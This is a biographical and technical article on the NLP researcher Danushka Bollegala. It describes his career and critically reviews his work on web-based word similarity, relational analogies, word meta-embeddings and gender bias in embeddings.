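# The career and research of Danushka Bollegala

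## Career in Tokyo, Liverpool and at Amazon

Danushka Bollegala is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. He comes from Colombo, Sri Lanka, and earned his degrees at the University of Tokyo. He has worked at the University of Liverpool since 2013 and is now a professor there. He also works for Amazon on product search. In their papers, he and his colleagues repeatedly argue that a program can measure the meanings of words, and the relations between them, from web text; that separately trained word vectors are worth combining; and that developers must measure and remove social bias in language systems.

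A computer needs numbers before it can compare words. A word embedding supplies them: it is a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a word, and a program learns it from text so that words used alike get similar vectors. To score how alike two vectors are, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

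cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If each word had only two numbers, "car" might be at (4, 3), "automobile" at (3, 4) and "banana" at (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5. For "car" and "automobile", the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For "car" and "banana", they add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling "automobile" to (6, 8) would not change its direction or its cosine with "car". Real embeddings are much longer. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) worked on embeddings with 300 numbers per word in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*.

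A language model is a program that estimates how likely a word is, given the words around it. Masked language models such as BERT learn to do this by filling in hidden words in sentences. Embeddings and language models both pick up patterns in their training text, including its prejudices. In this field, social bias means a system's unfair association of a social group with a trait, role or outcome. One test set that Kaneko and Bollegala used labels "manager" and "secretary" as a gender stereotype, and "hero" and "heroine" as words that differ in gender by definition.

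### Tokyo, 2000 to 2013

Bollegala held a Japanese government scholarship for foreign students from April 2000 to March 2007, according to *Danushka Bollegala*, the website with his curriculum vitae. In the University of Liverpool interview *Meet Professor Danushka Bollegala*, he traces his choice of field to a paper he read as an undergraduate, in which the computational linguist Mirella Lapata examined how to order the sentences of a summary to make it coherent. He had always loved mathematics and was studying Japanese at the time, and he was impressed that probabilities could model language.

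The influence shows in his first publications, from 2005, which were about ordering sentences in summaries of several documents. He wrote them with Naoaki Okazaki and Mitsuru Ishizuka, and the three returned to the problem in a 2012 journal article. That article is listed in his entry in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants, titled *ボレガラ ダヌシカ BOLLEGALA Danushka*.

According to the author note to Bollegala (2011), *Attributional and Relational Similarity on the Web*, he received his bachelor's degree in 2005, his master's in 2007 and his doctorate in 2009. Each of his three theses won his department's prize for the best thesis at its level, the doctoral one in 2010. During his master's he was also a research assistant at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public laboratory. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS),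 a government research funder, then gave him a doctoral fellowship from April 2007 and a postdoctoral one from October 2009 to March 2010. The official topic of his doctoral fellowship was how to tell apart things that share a name. By the time of KAKEN's *2008 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, he was approaching this problem through the similarity of relations between words.

That became half of his thesis, *A Study on Attributional and Relational Similarity between Word Pairs on the Web* (2009). Ishizuka supervised it, and Bollegala says weekly meetings with Yutaka Matsuo, another Tokyo researcher, also shaped the work. Two words have attributional similarity, which he equates with semantic similarity, when the things they name share attributes. For example, a car and an automobile both have four wheels and doors. Relational similarity holds between two pairs of words. An ostrich is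 a large bird and a lion is a large cat, so (ostrich, bird) resembles (lion, cat) even though ostriches and lions have little in common. In the thesis, Bollegala measures both kinds of similarity using a web search engine, then distinguishes people who share a name and finds the aliases of a single person. Tokyo conferred the doctorate on 28 September 2009, according to the university's repository record of the thesis (2012).

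In 2011, Bollegala won a Young Author Award from the Japan chapter of the IEEE Computer Society for his search-engine method for comparing words. He later chose this method when the University of Liverpool asked him for his proudest achievement. Also in 2011, he won a best-paper award at a conference on evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence later gave him its prize for the best journal paper of 2014–2015.

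Sources disagree about the title of the faculty post Bollegala held at Tokyo from April 2010 to August 2013. He gives it as "Assistant Professor", as does the note to his 2011 book. His University of Liverpool staff profile describes him as a former "lecturer", and KAKEN lists him as *kōshi*, the Japanese for lecturer, for every fiscal year from 2010 to 2013. The Japanese entry is probably the best guide to the formal rank, with "assistant professor" as a translation for readers abroad. KAKEN and Bollegala also give different end dates for a grant he led on adapting relation extraction (finding how two named things are connected in a text) to new subject areas. The end date is fiscal 2013 in KAKEN and 2015 in his own list. He left Japan in 2013, which may explain the earlier date.

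Before he moved to Britain, Bollegala was a visiting research fellow at Sussex throughout 2010, while he also held positions in Japan, and spent April to June 2011 at the Computer Laboratory in Cambridge.

### Liverpool since 2013

Bollegala joined Liverpool as a senior lecturer in August 2013 and became professor in October 2018. His own list of posts gives December 2018 as the end of the senior lectureship, so the listed dates overlap by three months. The December date is more likely to be wrong than the October one, since people tend to remember when they became professors.

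He leads the university's machine learning and NLP research groups. The NLP group's staff list includes the lecturers Procheta Sen, who studies information retrieval and the inner workings of models, and Meng Fang, who works on AI agents and robotics. Three doctoral students work on the variety of commonsense text that models generate, on compressing embeddings and on interpretability. Others on the list work elsewhere. Masahiro Kaneko, Bollegala's co-author on social bias, is at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, Yi Zhou is a lecturer at Cardiff, Huda Hakami teaches at Taif University in Saudi Arabia, and Taichi Aida is a research scientist at the Japanese company NEC.

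In the interview with the University of Liverpool, Bollegala said that supervising every student one to one becomes a bottleneck as a group grows. He sorts students into teams with shared interests and connects the junior ones with senior doctoral students and research associates. Some of his partnerships have lasted a long time. Okazaki, who was already his co-author in 2005, also wrote a 2026 paper with him, D. Oba and Kaneko. The paper, listed in the University of Liverpool's *Research outputs*, is about reducing the computation that a certain type of language model needs to generate text.

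Bollegala was a program chair of StarSEM 2024, a conference on the meaning of words and sentences, and chaired system demonstrations at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The University of Liverpool's *Professor Danushka Bollegala* also lists him as an associate editor of the *Journal of Social Computing* since 2017 and a grant reviewer for British, Irish and Israeli funders.

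His grants extend well beyond computer science. The *IMI1 Final Project Report* describes WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from September 2014 to December 2017 and aimed to use social media and phone apps to recognise adverse drug reactions. Bollegala was co-principal investigator, and he puts the grant at £471,000. He also co-wrote, with Sloane, Osanlou and colleagues, *Social media and pharmacovigilance*, a review of the uses and limits of such posts in drug-safety monitoring.

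He was principal investigator of the Digital Legal Assistant (£492,000, 2017–2020), under a British scheme that pairs universities with companies. This is probably the assistant for medical negligence cases that the University of Liverpool developed with Fletchers Solicitors and described in *AI and the law*. The firm's lawyers needed reasons for the assistant's results as well as accuracy.

The largest grant on his list is £2,807,430 for DynAIRx (2022–2024), on which he was a co-investigator. According to the University of Liverpool's *DynAIRx*, the project aims to produce tools that help family doctors and pharmacists find patients with two or more long-term conditions who might do better on a different combination of medicines. Bollegala is also a co-investigator on an £833,502 grant (2024–2027) to use deep learning to identify small molecules from their mass spectra.

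### Amazon and the counterfactual dataset

Bollegala has been an Amazon Scholar since January 2019. The programme lets academics work on Amazon's technical problems without leaving their universities, typically part-time or on sabbatical. Scholars may advise business leaders, guide junior researchers or take on a specific problem. Bollegala works for Amazon Search on retrieving and extracting information for product search.

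A good example of the work is a 2021 dataset that helps detect counterfactual statements, which describe things that did not or could not happen. Product search often draws on customer reviews, which contain such statements. Amazon Science's *Amazon releases dataset to help detect counterfactual phrases* gives the example of a customer who would have bought a shirt if it were available in red. A system that matches phrases finds "available in red" and may offer the shirt to someone looking for a red one.

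Bollegala worked with O'Neill, Rozenshtein and colleagues on *I Wish I Would Have Loved This One, But I Didn't* (2021), which collected 10,000 English, 7,000 German and 7,000 Japanese review sentences to train counterfactual detectors. An earlier study had found counterfactuals in only 1–2% of sentences, so random sampling would have wasted most of the annotators' time. The team instead searched for clue phrases such as "I wish", and professional linguists judged each sentence. For English, the team added 4,977 similar sentences without clue phrases, of which only 76 were counterfactual. Counterfactuals make up 10% of the final English dataset, 69.1% of the German and 9.5% of the Japanese.

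Selecting sentences by clue phrase creates a risk that a classifier may learn to spot "wish" and ignore the rest of the sentence. The team therefore trained classifiers both with the clues visible and with them hidden. They scored the classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Accuracy can mislead here because a program that always answered "no" would be right on 90.5% of the Japanese sentences.

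| Classifier | Clue phrases | English (clue sentences only) | English (all) | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | visible | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | hidden | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Multilingual BERT | visible | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | hidden | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Support vector machine on word counts | visible | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
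| Support vector machine on word counts | hidden | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT are masked language models trained on about a hundred languages. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that such models are robust to the selection bias, and the English scores mostly support this. The German scores support it less, with XLM-RoBERTa dropping from 0.80 to 0.59. However, even a classifier that used the whole sentence should score somewhat lower when a clue is hidden, because hiding it removes real evidence. In Japanese, the older word-count method scored highest, possibly because the multilingual models split up the verb endings that carry the counterfactual meaning.

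The team found that translating test sentences into English and running English-trained detectors on them worked less well than training detectors in the original language. For German, the best score with translation was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a detector trained on German. For Japanese, the scores were 0.28 and 0.49. In *Zero-shot Cross-Lingual Counterfactual Detection via Automatic Extraction and Prediction of Clue Phrases*, Ushio and Bollegala (2022) then looked for methods that need no labelled examples in the target language. Other researchers also worked on the problem of clue phrases. *Topic-aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection* (2024) presents a detector designed to correct for them. When trained on German reviews and tested on Japanese ones, it beat multilingual BERT by 9.6 points of F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

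The counterfactual paper lists both of Bollegala's affiliations and his Amazon email address. The same year, Kaneko and Bollegala published their dictionary paper on removing social bias from word embeddings. They state in a footnote that Bollegala holds the two appointments concurrently, that the work took place at Liverpool and that it "is not associated with Amazon". In the Amazon work, O'Neill and colleagues also warn about bias. They did not filter biased opinions out of the reviews, and they suspected that prejudices in the pretrained models could pass into their detectors.

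## Measuring the similarity of words and relations from web text

A program can judge how similar two words are in meaning by looking them up in WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. The fewer links between two words, the more similar they should be. In *Measuring Semantic Similarity between Words Using Web Search Engines* (2007), Bollegala, Matsuo and Ishizuka objected that editors cannot keep such a resource up to date at a reasonable cost. On the web, for instance, "apple" is often associated with computers, a sense that most general dictionaries lacked. WordNet listed the jaguar as a cat but not as a car, and it left out most names of people and companies. Search engines cover all of these because people write about them online, so the three researchers set out to measure similarity from search results.

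### The 2007 measure

For any query, a search engine gives a page count and a list of snippets, the short extracts that show the query words in context. Raw page counts are misleading. Google returned 49 million pages for "car" and "apple" together but only 11.3 million for "car" and "automobile". The team therefore adapted four standard formulas that also take into account how common each word is by itself. Suppose that word P is on 100 pages, word Q is on 50, both are on 30, and the engine covers 10,000 pages in all (these counts are invented):

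| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebJaccard | both / (P + Q − both) | 30/120 = 0.25 |
| WebDice | 2 × both / (P + Q) | 60/150 = 0.40 |
| WebOverlap | both / the smaller of P and Q | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| WebPMI | log₂(both × all pages / (P × Q)) | log₂ 60 = 5.91 |

WebPMI compares the number of pages the two words share with the number expected by chance. If the words were unrelated, they would be expected to share about 0.5 pages (100 × 50 / 10,000), and 30 pages is 60 times that. All four scores are zero when the words share five pages or fewer, since so few shared pages could be a coincidence.

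Page counts do not show how two words are connected, so the team also used lexical patterns, short word sequences that link two words in text. For example, the program extracts "X is the largest Y" from a snippet in which the jaguar "is the largest cat". To find which patterns signal similarity, the team collected Google snippets for 5,000 pairs of synonyms from WordNet and 5,000 random pairs of nouns. The synonyms alone produced 4,562,471 different patterns, 80% of which occurred fewer than ten times.

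The team ranked the patterns with a chi-squared test, which gives a high score to a pattern whose frequency differs between synonyms and random pairs by more than chance would explain. If a pattern occurs s times in the synonym snippets and r times in the random ones, and all patterns together occur S and R times, the score simplifies to:

χ² = (S + R)(sR − rS)² / (SR(s + r)(S + R − s − r))

If S and R are both 1,000, a pattern that occurs 20 times in each set scores 0, and one that occurs 30 times with synonyms and 10 times with random pairs scores about 10.2. The team kept the 200 highest-scoring patterns.

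Each word pair then has 204 numbers: the four page-count scores and the relative frequencies of the 200 patterns. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, learns from these numbers to tell synonyms from random pairs. For a new pair, a further formula converts the distance from the boundary into the probability that the two words are synonyms, and this probability is the similarity score. WebDice received the largest weight, followed by patterns such as "X/Y" and "X or Y". People also write "hot or cold", so the measure may well score some opposites as similar.

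### How far the results support it

The main test used the Miller-Charles set, 30 pairs of nouns that 38 people had rated from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (synonyms). Most researchers use only 28 of the pairs because early versions of WordNet lacked the other two. The 2007 measure had a correlation of 0.834 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The next best web-based measure, which checks whether each word appears in the top snippets for the other, had a correlation of 0.693 and gave "boy" and "lad" a similarity of zero. WebPMI, the best of the page-count scores, had a correlation of 0.548 when used alone. The 2007 measure also made mistakes, such as giving "coast" and "hill" 0.874 out of 1 when people had given them 0.87 out of 4.

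The second test is more relevant to the team's argument because it used names that WordNet mostly lacks. The team took the names of 50 people, ten each from tennis, golf, acting, politics and science, and had a program repeatedly merge the most similar groups until five were left. The F1 score was 0.79 with the new measure and 0.64 with the best competing measure.

I would put more weight on the names than on the 0.834.

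With only 28 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.67 to 0.92, which includes the best rival's score. The team also used these same ratings to choose the number of patterns, the type of support vector machine and the mix of training examples, keeping the settings that agreed best with them. Changing only the type of machine moved the correlation between 0.53 and 0.83. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *An Integrated Approach to Measuring Semantic Similarity between Words* (2007), plots correlations of no more than 0.80 as the number of patterns varies. The 0.834 result came from the best-scoring mix of training examples, so it probably overstates how well the measure would do on new words.

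The figure is also reported inconsistently. It is 0.8129 in the table that compares the measure with WordNet-based methods, and the companion paper swaps the two numbers. Recalculating from the 28 published scores gives 0.8345, so 0.834 is probably right. At 0.834 the measure ranks above a WordNet-based method that scored 0.822, and at 0.8129 it ranks below it. The best WordNet-based method scored 0.891, close to the 0.90 that human raters achieve when they repeat the exercise. For ordinary nouns, then, a hand-built dictionary still did at least as well. The measure also depends on WordNet for its training synonyms, but it can then score words that WordNet lacks, and this wider coverage is the strongest argument for using web text.

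Search engine counts are also unstable. In *Googleology is Bad Science* (2007), Kilgarriff repeated 30 queries a day later and found that six of the counts had changed by a factor of two. In the invented example above, halving the joint count from 30 to 15 would cut WebJaccard from 0.25 to 0.11 and WebDice from 0.40 to 0.20. Search companies also don't disclose how they rank results, so outsiders can't tell how the top snippets are biased. Kilgarriff wanted researchers to download large parts of the web and index them openly instead. Both problems can affect the 2007 measure, though its patterns may reduce the effect of a bad count. The team continued to use search engines and published the journal article *A Web Search Engine-Based Approach to Measure Semantic Similarity between Words* in 2011.

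### Comparing relations

Measuring relational similarity, the likeness between the relations in two word pairs, is harder than measuring the similarity of two words. Two words can have several relations at once, their relations can change (a company may buy its competitor), and writers express the same relation in many ways. *Measuring the Similarity between Implicit Semantic Relations from the Web* (Bollegala, Matsuo and Ishizuka, 2009) addresses the problem in three steps.

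They first collected snippets for each word pair and extracted patterns of up to five words. The patterns may skip words, so a headline containing "Google to acquire YouTube" yields both "X to acquire Y" and "X acquire Y". The word "not" is never skipped, because "X is not a Y" would become "X is a Y".

The second step groups patterns that express the same relation. Such patterns should occur with the same word pairs, so the program gives each pattern a vector recording how often it occurs with each pair. The vectors for "Y CEO X" and "Y chief executive X" have a cosine similarity of 0.969. On a test set of names, the team had 148,655 patterns, and comparing each with every other would have taken about 11 billion calculations. Their algorithm instead goes through the list once, from the most common pattern to the rarest. It adds each pattern to the most similar cluster if the cosine is above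 a threshold, and otherwise starts a new cluster. With the threshold at 0.905, this produced 10,447 clusters.

So strict a threshold keeps some equivalent patterns apart. "X buys Y" and "X acquires Y" have a cosine of only 0.853, and two of the largest clusters centre on "acquire" and "buy". The third step makes up for this with a learned distance. Each word pair becomes a vector that records how often it occurs with each cluster, and the distance between two such vectors x and y is:

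d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

M is a grid of weights. If it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, d is the ordinary squared distance. Suppose one pair of companies occurs only with "acquire", giving (1, 0), and another only with "buy", giving (0, 1). Their ordinary squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. If M instead has 0.8 in its two off-diagonal places, the distance falls to 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. The program learns M from examples, bringing analogous pairs together and pushing others apart while changing the ordinary distance as little as possible.

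The team tested the method on 100 pairs of names with five relations, such as that between a chief executive and a company. It assigned 93% of the pairs to the right relation, compared with 90% when the team used ordinary distance with the same clusters. The learned distance made a clearer improvement in the ranking of similar pairs. Birthplaces were the hardest relation, because web pages link people to many places where they were not born. In another 2009 paper, *A Relational Model of Semantic Similarity*, the same researchers used clusters of patterns to compare single words.

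### The analogy questions

A more established test consists of 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In one question, the pair most like ostrich and bird is lion and cat, and the wrong choices include ewe and sheep. In their first attempt at the test, *WWW sits the SAT* (2008), Bollegala, Matsuo and Ishizuka trained a support vector machine on the patterns that two word pairs share.

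The leading method at the time was Latent Relational Analysis (LRA), which Turney (2006) describes in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*. LRA creates extra word pairs by replacing words with near-synonyms from a thesaurus, counts how often 4,000 patterns occur with each pair in a corpus of 50 billion words, and compresses the resulting table before comparing pairs by cosine similarity.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Running time |
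|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | |
| Bollegala and colleagues, 2008 | 40.1% | just under 6 hours |
| LRA without the thesaurus | 49.5% | |
| Bollegala and colleagues, 2009 | 51.1% | under 6 hours |
| LRA | 56.1% | almost 9 days |
| Students (estimate) | 57% | |

LRA's score often appears as 56.4%, the figure in Turney's earlier paper, *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005). LRA skipped four questions, and 56.4% seems to be the average of its scores on all the questions (56.1%) and on those it attempted (56.8%). The students' 57% is an estimate based on their results on all the verbal questions in the SAT, as they did not take this set of 374.

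The 2009 method was much faster than LRA but scored five percentage points lower, a difference of 19 questions. Most of the gain in speed is real, since the method searches for patterns only in snippets it has already downloaded. But LRA's nine days include deliberate pauses of 20 seconds between queries to an online thesaurus, which Turney added out of courtesy to its other users. He made 4,488 queries, one for each word in 2,244 pairs, and the pauses account for all of the 24 hours and 56 minutes he lists for that step. On the other hand, the nine days understate the computing LRA needed, because another step took 110 hours on 16 processors.

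Bollegala and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no synonym dictionary, which would rarely cover names. LRA's thesaurus does explain its lead, as its score falls to 49.5% without the thesaurus. But a program generated that thesaurus from newspaper text, so LRA's success is also evidence that text can replace hand-built resources. LRA also needed no example questions, whereas the Tokyo methods learned from four-fifths of the questions before answering the rest.

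### Subtracting word vectors

Word embeddings make comparing relations much faster, because a program that has stored a vector for each word needs no further searches. The simplest method, PairDiff, represents the relation between two words by subtracting one vector from the other, which cancels what the words share and keeps how they differ. Suppose the first number in a vector reflects the country and the second whether the word names a capital. Tokyo might be (3, 1), Japan (3, 0), Paris (−2, 1) and France (−2, 0). Tokyo minus Japan and Paris minus France both give (0, 1).

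Researchers had found that this works surprisingly well, and Hakami, Hayashi and Bollegala (2018), in *Why does PairDiff work?*, looked for the reason. They considered a broad family of formulas for combining the vectors h and t of two words:

r(h, t) = hᵀAt + Ph + Qt

The first term multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, with weights A. The other two terms transform each vector separately. PairDiff is the case where A is zero, P leaves h unchanged and Q reverses the sign of t. A good formula should give analogous pairs similar results and other pairs different ones, so the researchers defined the loss as the squared distance between analogous pairs minus the squared distance between non-analogous ones.

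Their theorem assumes that the different positions in the vectors are uncorrelated, that each position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the word pairs are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the expected loss does not depend on A. If training also penalises large weights, A shrinks to zero and only Ph + Qt remains.

This explains why multiplying the vectors together does not help, but it gives no reason to prefer subtraction. In the 2017 preprint *Why PairDiff works?*, the expected loss is zero for every choice of P and Q, so adding the vectors would work as well as subtracting them. The independence assumption is probably the cause, because analogous pairs are useful precisely when their vectors are related. The proof also sets the average product of matching entries in the vectors of two related words to 1, which does not follow from a variance of 1.

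The experiments support subtraction better. Hakami and colleagues built six kinds of embeddings, each with 50 numbers per word, and found that correlations between positions were small, averaging at most 0.082. They then trained the formula on about 48,000 examples covering 40 relations. In all six cases A shrank towards zero, and the weights on the two words became roughly equal and opposite, as in PairDiff. But they had restricted P and Q to a single number each, so training could adjust the balance between the two words but not produce a more complicated transformation.

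On the SAT questions, the trained formula matched PairDiff's score of 35.16%. The 2009 method scored much higher, at 51.1%, but the comparison is uneven because the embeddings were small and the formula was not trained on any SAT questions. PairDiff also allows only one relation per word pair, while the 2009 method could count several in separate clusters. For example, an ostrich is both a large bird and a flightless one.

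## Word embeddings and how to combine them

Separately trained word embeddings can capture very different information. Bollegala, Hayashi and Kawarabayashi (2017) give the example of "bank" in *Think Globally, Embed Locally*. Its nearest neighbours are "credit", "financial" and "cash" in one embedding but "river", "valley" and "marsh" in another trained on the same text. The researchers conclude that embeddings hold complementary information, so combining several may work better than using any one of them. The combination is called a meta-embedding, and the embeddings that go into it are its source embeddings. Building a meta-embedding requires only the finished vectors of its sources. This is useful because copyright may make the original training text unavailable, as Bollegala and O'Neill (2022) point out in *A Survey on Word Meta-Embedding Learning*.

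### Training on text and a dictionary together

A program can also combine different kinds of information while learning the vectors. *Jointly learning word embeddings using a corpus and a knowledge base* (Alsuhaibani, Bollegala and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this with web text and WordNet. If a corpus mentions cats or dogs only in the sentence "I like both cats and dogs", the text alone doesn't indicate that "cat" should be closer to "dog" than to "like". A knowledge base that lists both animals as pets adds that information.

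The team started from GloVe, a method that gives each word two vectors, one for its use as a target word and one for its use as context. GloVe adjusts the vectors until they predict how often words occur near each other. The team added a second term to the error that GloVe minimises:

J = J_corpus + λ · ½ Σ R(i, j) ‖wᵢ − w̃ⱼ‖²

J_corpus is GloVe's prediction error, wᵢ is the target vector of word i, and w̃ⱼ is the context vector of word j. R(i, j) is 1 if WordNet links the two words and 0 otherwise, so unlinked words add nothing to the dictionary term. For linked words at (1, 2) and (4, 6), the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, and training can reduce the error by moving them closer. The team set λ, the weight of the dictionary, to 10,000 after trying different values on a separate set of word pairs.

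Adding 87,060 synonym links from a dictionary of meanings to two billion words of text raised the correlation with human ratings on MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs, from 0.702 to 0.737. Accuracy on the Google analogy questions rose from 62.5% to 66.0%. Both gains were statistically significant. Surprisingly, given that the dictionary records meanings, it helped mostly with the grammatical analogies (65.5% to 71.0%) and very little with the semantic ones (58.9% to 59.9%).

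Alsuhaibani and colleagues write that adding WordNet always helped, but when they used links between opposites, the correlation on SimLex, another set of rated word pairs, fell slightly, from 0.3274 to 0.3268. The added term pulls linked words together whatever the link means, so it also pulls "hot" towards "cold". A simpler method called retrofitting, which adjusts finished vectors to fit a dictionary, did better than joint training with synonyms on SimLex (0.394 against 0.349) and on semantic analogies (61.1% against 59.9%). Joint training did better on most of the other tests, but it requires learning the vectors from the text again.

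### Concatenation and averaging

The simplest way to build a meta-embedding is concatenation, which puts a word's vectors end to end. It loses no information, but two sources with 300 numbers per word produce a vector of 600. Averaging takes the mean of the vectors at each position, so the result stays at 300. This seems like a mistake because training starts from random numbers, so the tenth position in one embedding has nothing to do with the tenth in another.

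Coates and Bollegala (2018), in *Frustratingly Easy Meta-Embedding*, explain why it can work anyway. Take two words, and let a be the difference between their vectors in the first source and b the difference in the second. Their distance in the meta-embedding is then:

- concatenation: √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)
- averaging: ½ √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a · b)

If a and b are at right angles, a · b is zero and averaging gives half the distance that concatenation does. For example, differences of (3, 0) and (0, 4) give 5 with concatenation and 2.5 with averaging. If this held for every pair of words, averaging would preserve all relative distances. But (3, 0) and (4, 0) give 5 and 3.5, and (3, 0) and (−4, 0) give 5 and 0.5. In the last case, averaging puts the two words only 0.5 apart, even though they are 3 apart in one source and 4 apart in the other.

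Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Coates and Bollegala checked this on 200,000 random word pairs for each combination of sources and found average angles between 89.4° and 90.2°, with a standard deviation of about 6°. If a and b are equally long, a 6° deviation from perpendicular changes the averaged distance by about 5%. However, most random pairs are unrelated words, and the benchmarks depend heavily on distances between related ones.

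The table shows some of their results. CBOW is a word2vec embedding trained on news, and HLBL is an older, weaker embedding.

| Embedding | Numbers per word | Rare words (correlation) | SimLex (correlation) | Google analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 0.487 | 0.453 | 68.7% |
| CBOW | 300 | 0.534 | 0.442 | 67.1% |
| GloVe and CBOW, averaged | 300 | 0.529 | 0.465 | 73.8% |
| GloVe and CBOW, concatenated | 600 | 0.548 | 0.463 | 75.5% |
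| GloVe and HLBL, averaged | 300 | 0.446 | 0.388 | 49.5% |
| GloVe and HLBL, concatenated | 400 | 0.464 | 0.400 | 53.8% |

Concatenating GloVe and CBOW outperformed each source alone on all six of the paper's benchmarks, while averaging them did so on two. Adding HLBL to GloVe gave much worse results than GloVe alone, so the choice of sources matters a lot.

### The locally linear method

Bollegala, Hayashi and Kawarabayashi avoided comparing positions across sources altogether. In the first step of their method, the program finds each word's nearest neighbours in every source and works out how to rebuild the word's vector from theirs:

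minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ ‖vᵢ − Σᵤ wᵥᵤ uᵢ‖²

Here vᵢ is the vector of word v in source i, u runs over the word's neighbours in that source, and wᵥᵤ is the weight of neighbour u. The weights for a word add up to 1 and are the same in all sources. If a word lies halfway between the same two neighbours in both sources, each neighbour gets a weight of 0.5.

In the second step, the program sets the old vectors aside and looks for new ones that fit these weights as closely as possible. A neighbour counts once for each source in which it appears, so neighbours that several sources share have more influence. The method also works for words that appear in only one source. The team's five sources had 2.8 million words in total, but only 35,965 appeared in all five.

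The method had the best score on all 12 benchmarks when compared with concatenation and three other ways of combining the same sources. On the Google analogies it reached 89.9%, compared with 77.0% for the next best combination and 75.2% for the best single source. The gains were much smaller for classifying whole texts, with 71.3% against 71.0% on movie reviews. The team had also used one of the 12 benchmarks, the Miller-Charles set, to choose the method's settings, as Bollegala had done with the 2007 measure.

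They also tested complementarity directly by dividing the words of MEN into two overlapping sets, collecting Wikipedia sentences for each, and training one embedding on each collection. The meta-embedding beat both source embeddings at every degree of overlap, and by more when the overlap was small. Some of that gain probably came from filling gaps in vocabulary, which is useful but doesn't show that the vectors for shared words improved.

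### Whether the complex methods earn their cost

The locally linear paper did not compare its method with averaging, and the averaging preprint compared averaging only with concatenation and the source embeddings. García-Ferrero, Agerri and Rigau (2021) ran the same tests on the methods in *Benchmarking Meta-embeddings*. They found that fastText, a single embedding, scored anywhere from 39.5% to 84.1% on the Google analogies, depending on how they handled capital letters, unknown words and vocabulary size. Such choices may explain why CBOW scored 67.1% in one of Bollegala's papers and 75.2% in the other.

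García-Ferrero and colleagues also proposed a more careful kind of averaging, which first centres each source, scales its vectors to the same length and rotates it to line up with the others. Rotation makes the positions comparable without changing the distances within a source. They combined fastText with embeddings that draw on WordNet, on a database of paraphrases, and on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. The word tests in the table cover similarity, analogies and sorting words into categories. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

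| Method | Word tests (average) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| fastText alone | 67.8 | 60.5 |
| Concatenation | 70.1 | 52.4 |
| Locally linear | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Autoencoder | 67.6 | 53.2 |
| Averaging with rotation | 70.6 | 58.2 |
| Averaging without rotation | 66.7 | 58.0 |

The locally linear score is unfairly low because the published code kept only the words that all the sources shared. The autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sources and learns to reconstruct them, did not have this limitation. It scored below concatenation on the word tests and slightly above it on GLUE, but averaging with rotation beat it on both. On this evidence, the complex methods are not worth using. Averaging does need the rotation, since without it the sources' average scored below fastText alone.

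The benchmark results support the idea that embeddings complement each other, but only on tests of single words. Combining two embeddings trained on text scored 67.9, hardly better than fastText, whereas combining fastText with the ConceptNet embedding scored 69.1. On GLUE, no combination beat fastText.

Bollegala and O'Neill acknowledge the GLUE result in their survey. They also find that concatenation is competitive across the published work and that averaging is not always as good. They report that autoencoders perform best among methods that need no labelled data. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 benchmark, though they warn that most papers use different sources and settings. When labelled examples are available, they recommend training the meta-embedding for the task, but it is unclear whether it would work well on another task.

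Concatenation also has some theoretical support. In *Learning Meta Word Embeddings by Unsupervised Weighted Concatenation of Source Embeddings*, Bollegala (2022) compares the table of inner products between all pairs of word vectors in a meta-embedding with the same table for an ideal one. He derives an upper limit on the difference and chooses a weight for each position in each source embedding to lower that limit. The weights need no labelled data, but the method has to estimate the ideal embedding, which is unknown. He reports that weighting individual positions consistently beat earlier methods.

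### What combining does to gender bias

If combining source embeddings reinforces the patterns they share, it may also reinforce the biases they share. In *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) combined four embeddings in five ways and measured the bias of the results with three tests. The table shows scores from two of them. WEAT measures how much more strongly one group of words is associated with certain attributes than another group is. SemBias gives the percentage of questions on which a stereotyped or unrelated pair of words matches the difference between "he" and "she" better than a pair such as "hero" and "heroine" does. Lower scores are better on both tests.

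| Embedding | WEAT | SemBias |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the four sources | 1.22 | 15.6 |
| Averaging | 1.46 | 18.0 |
| Concatenation | 1.33 | 16.6 |
| Locally linear | 1.39 | 30.0 |
| Globally linear | 1.31 | 16.8 |
| Autoencoder | 1.28 | 11.1 |

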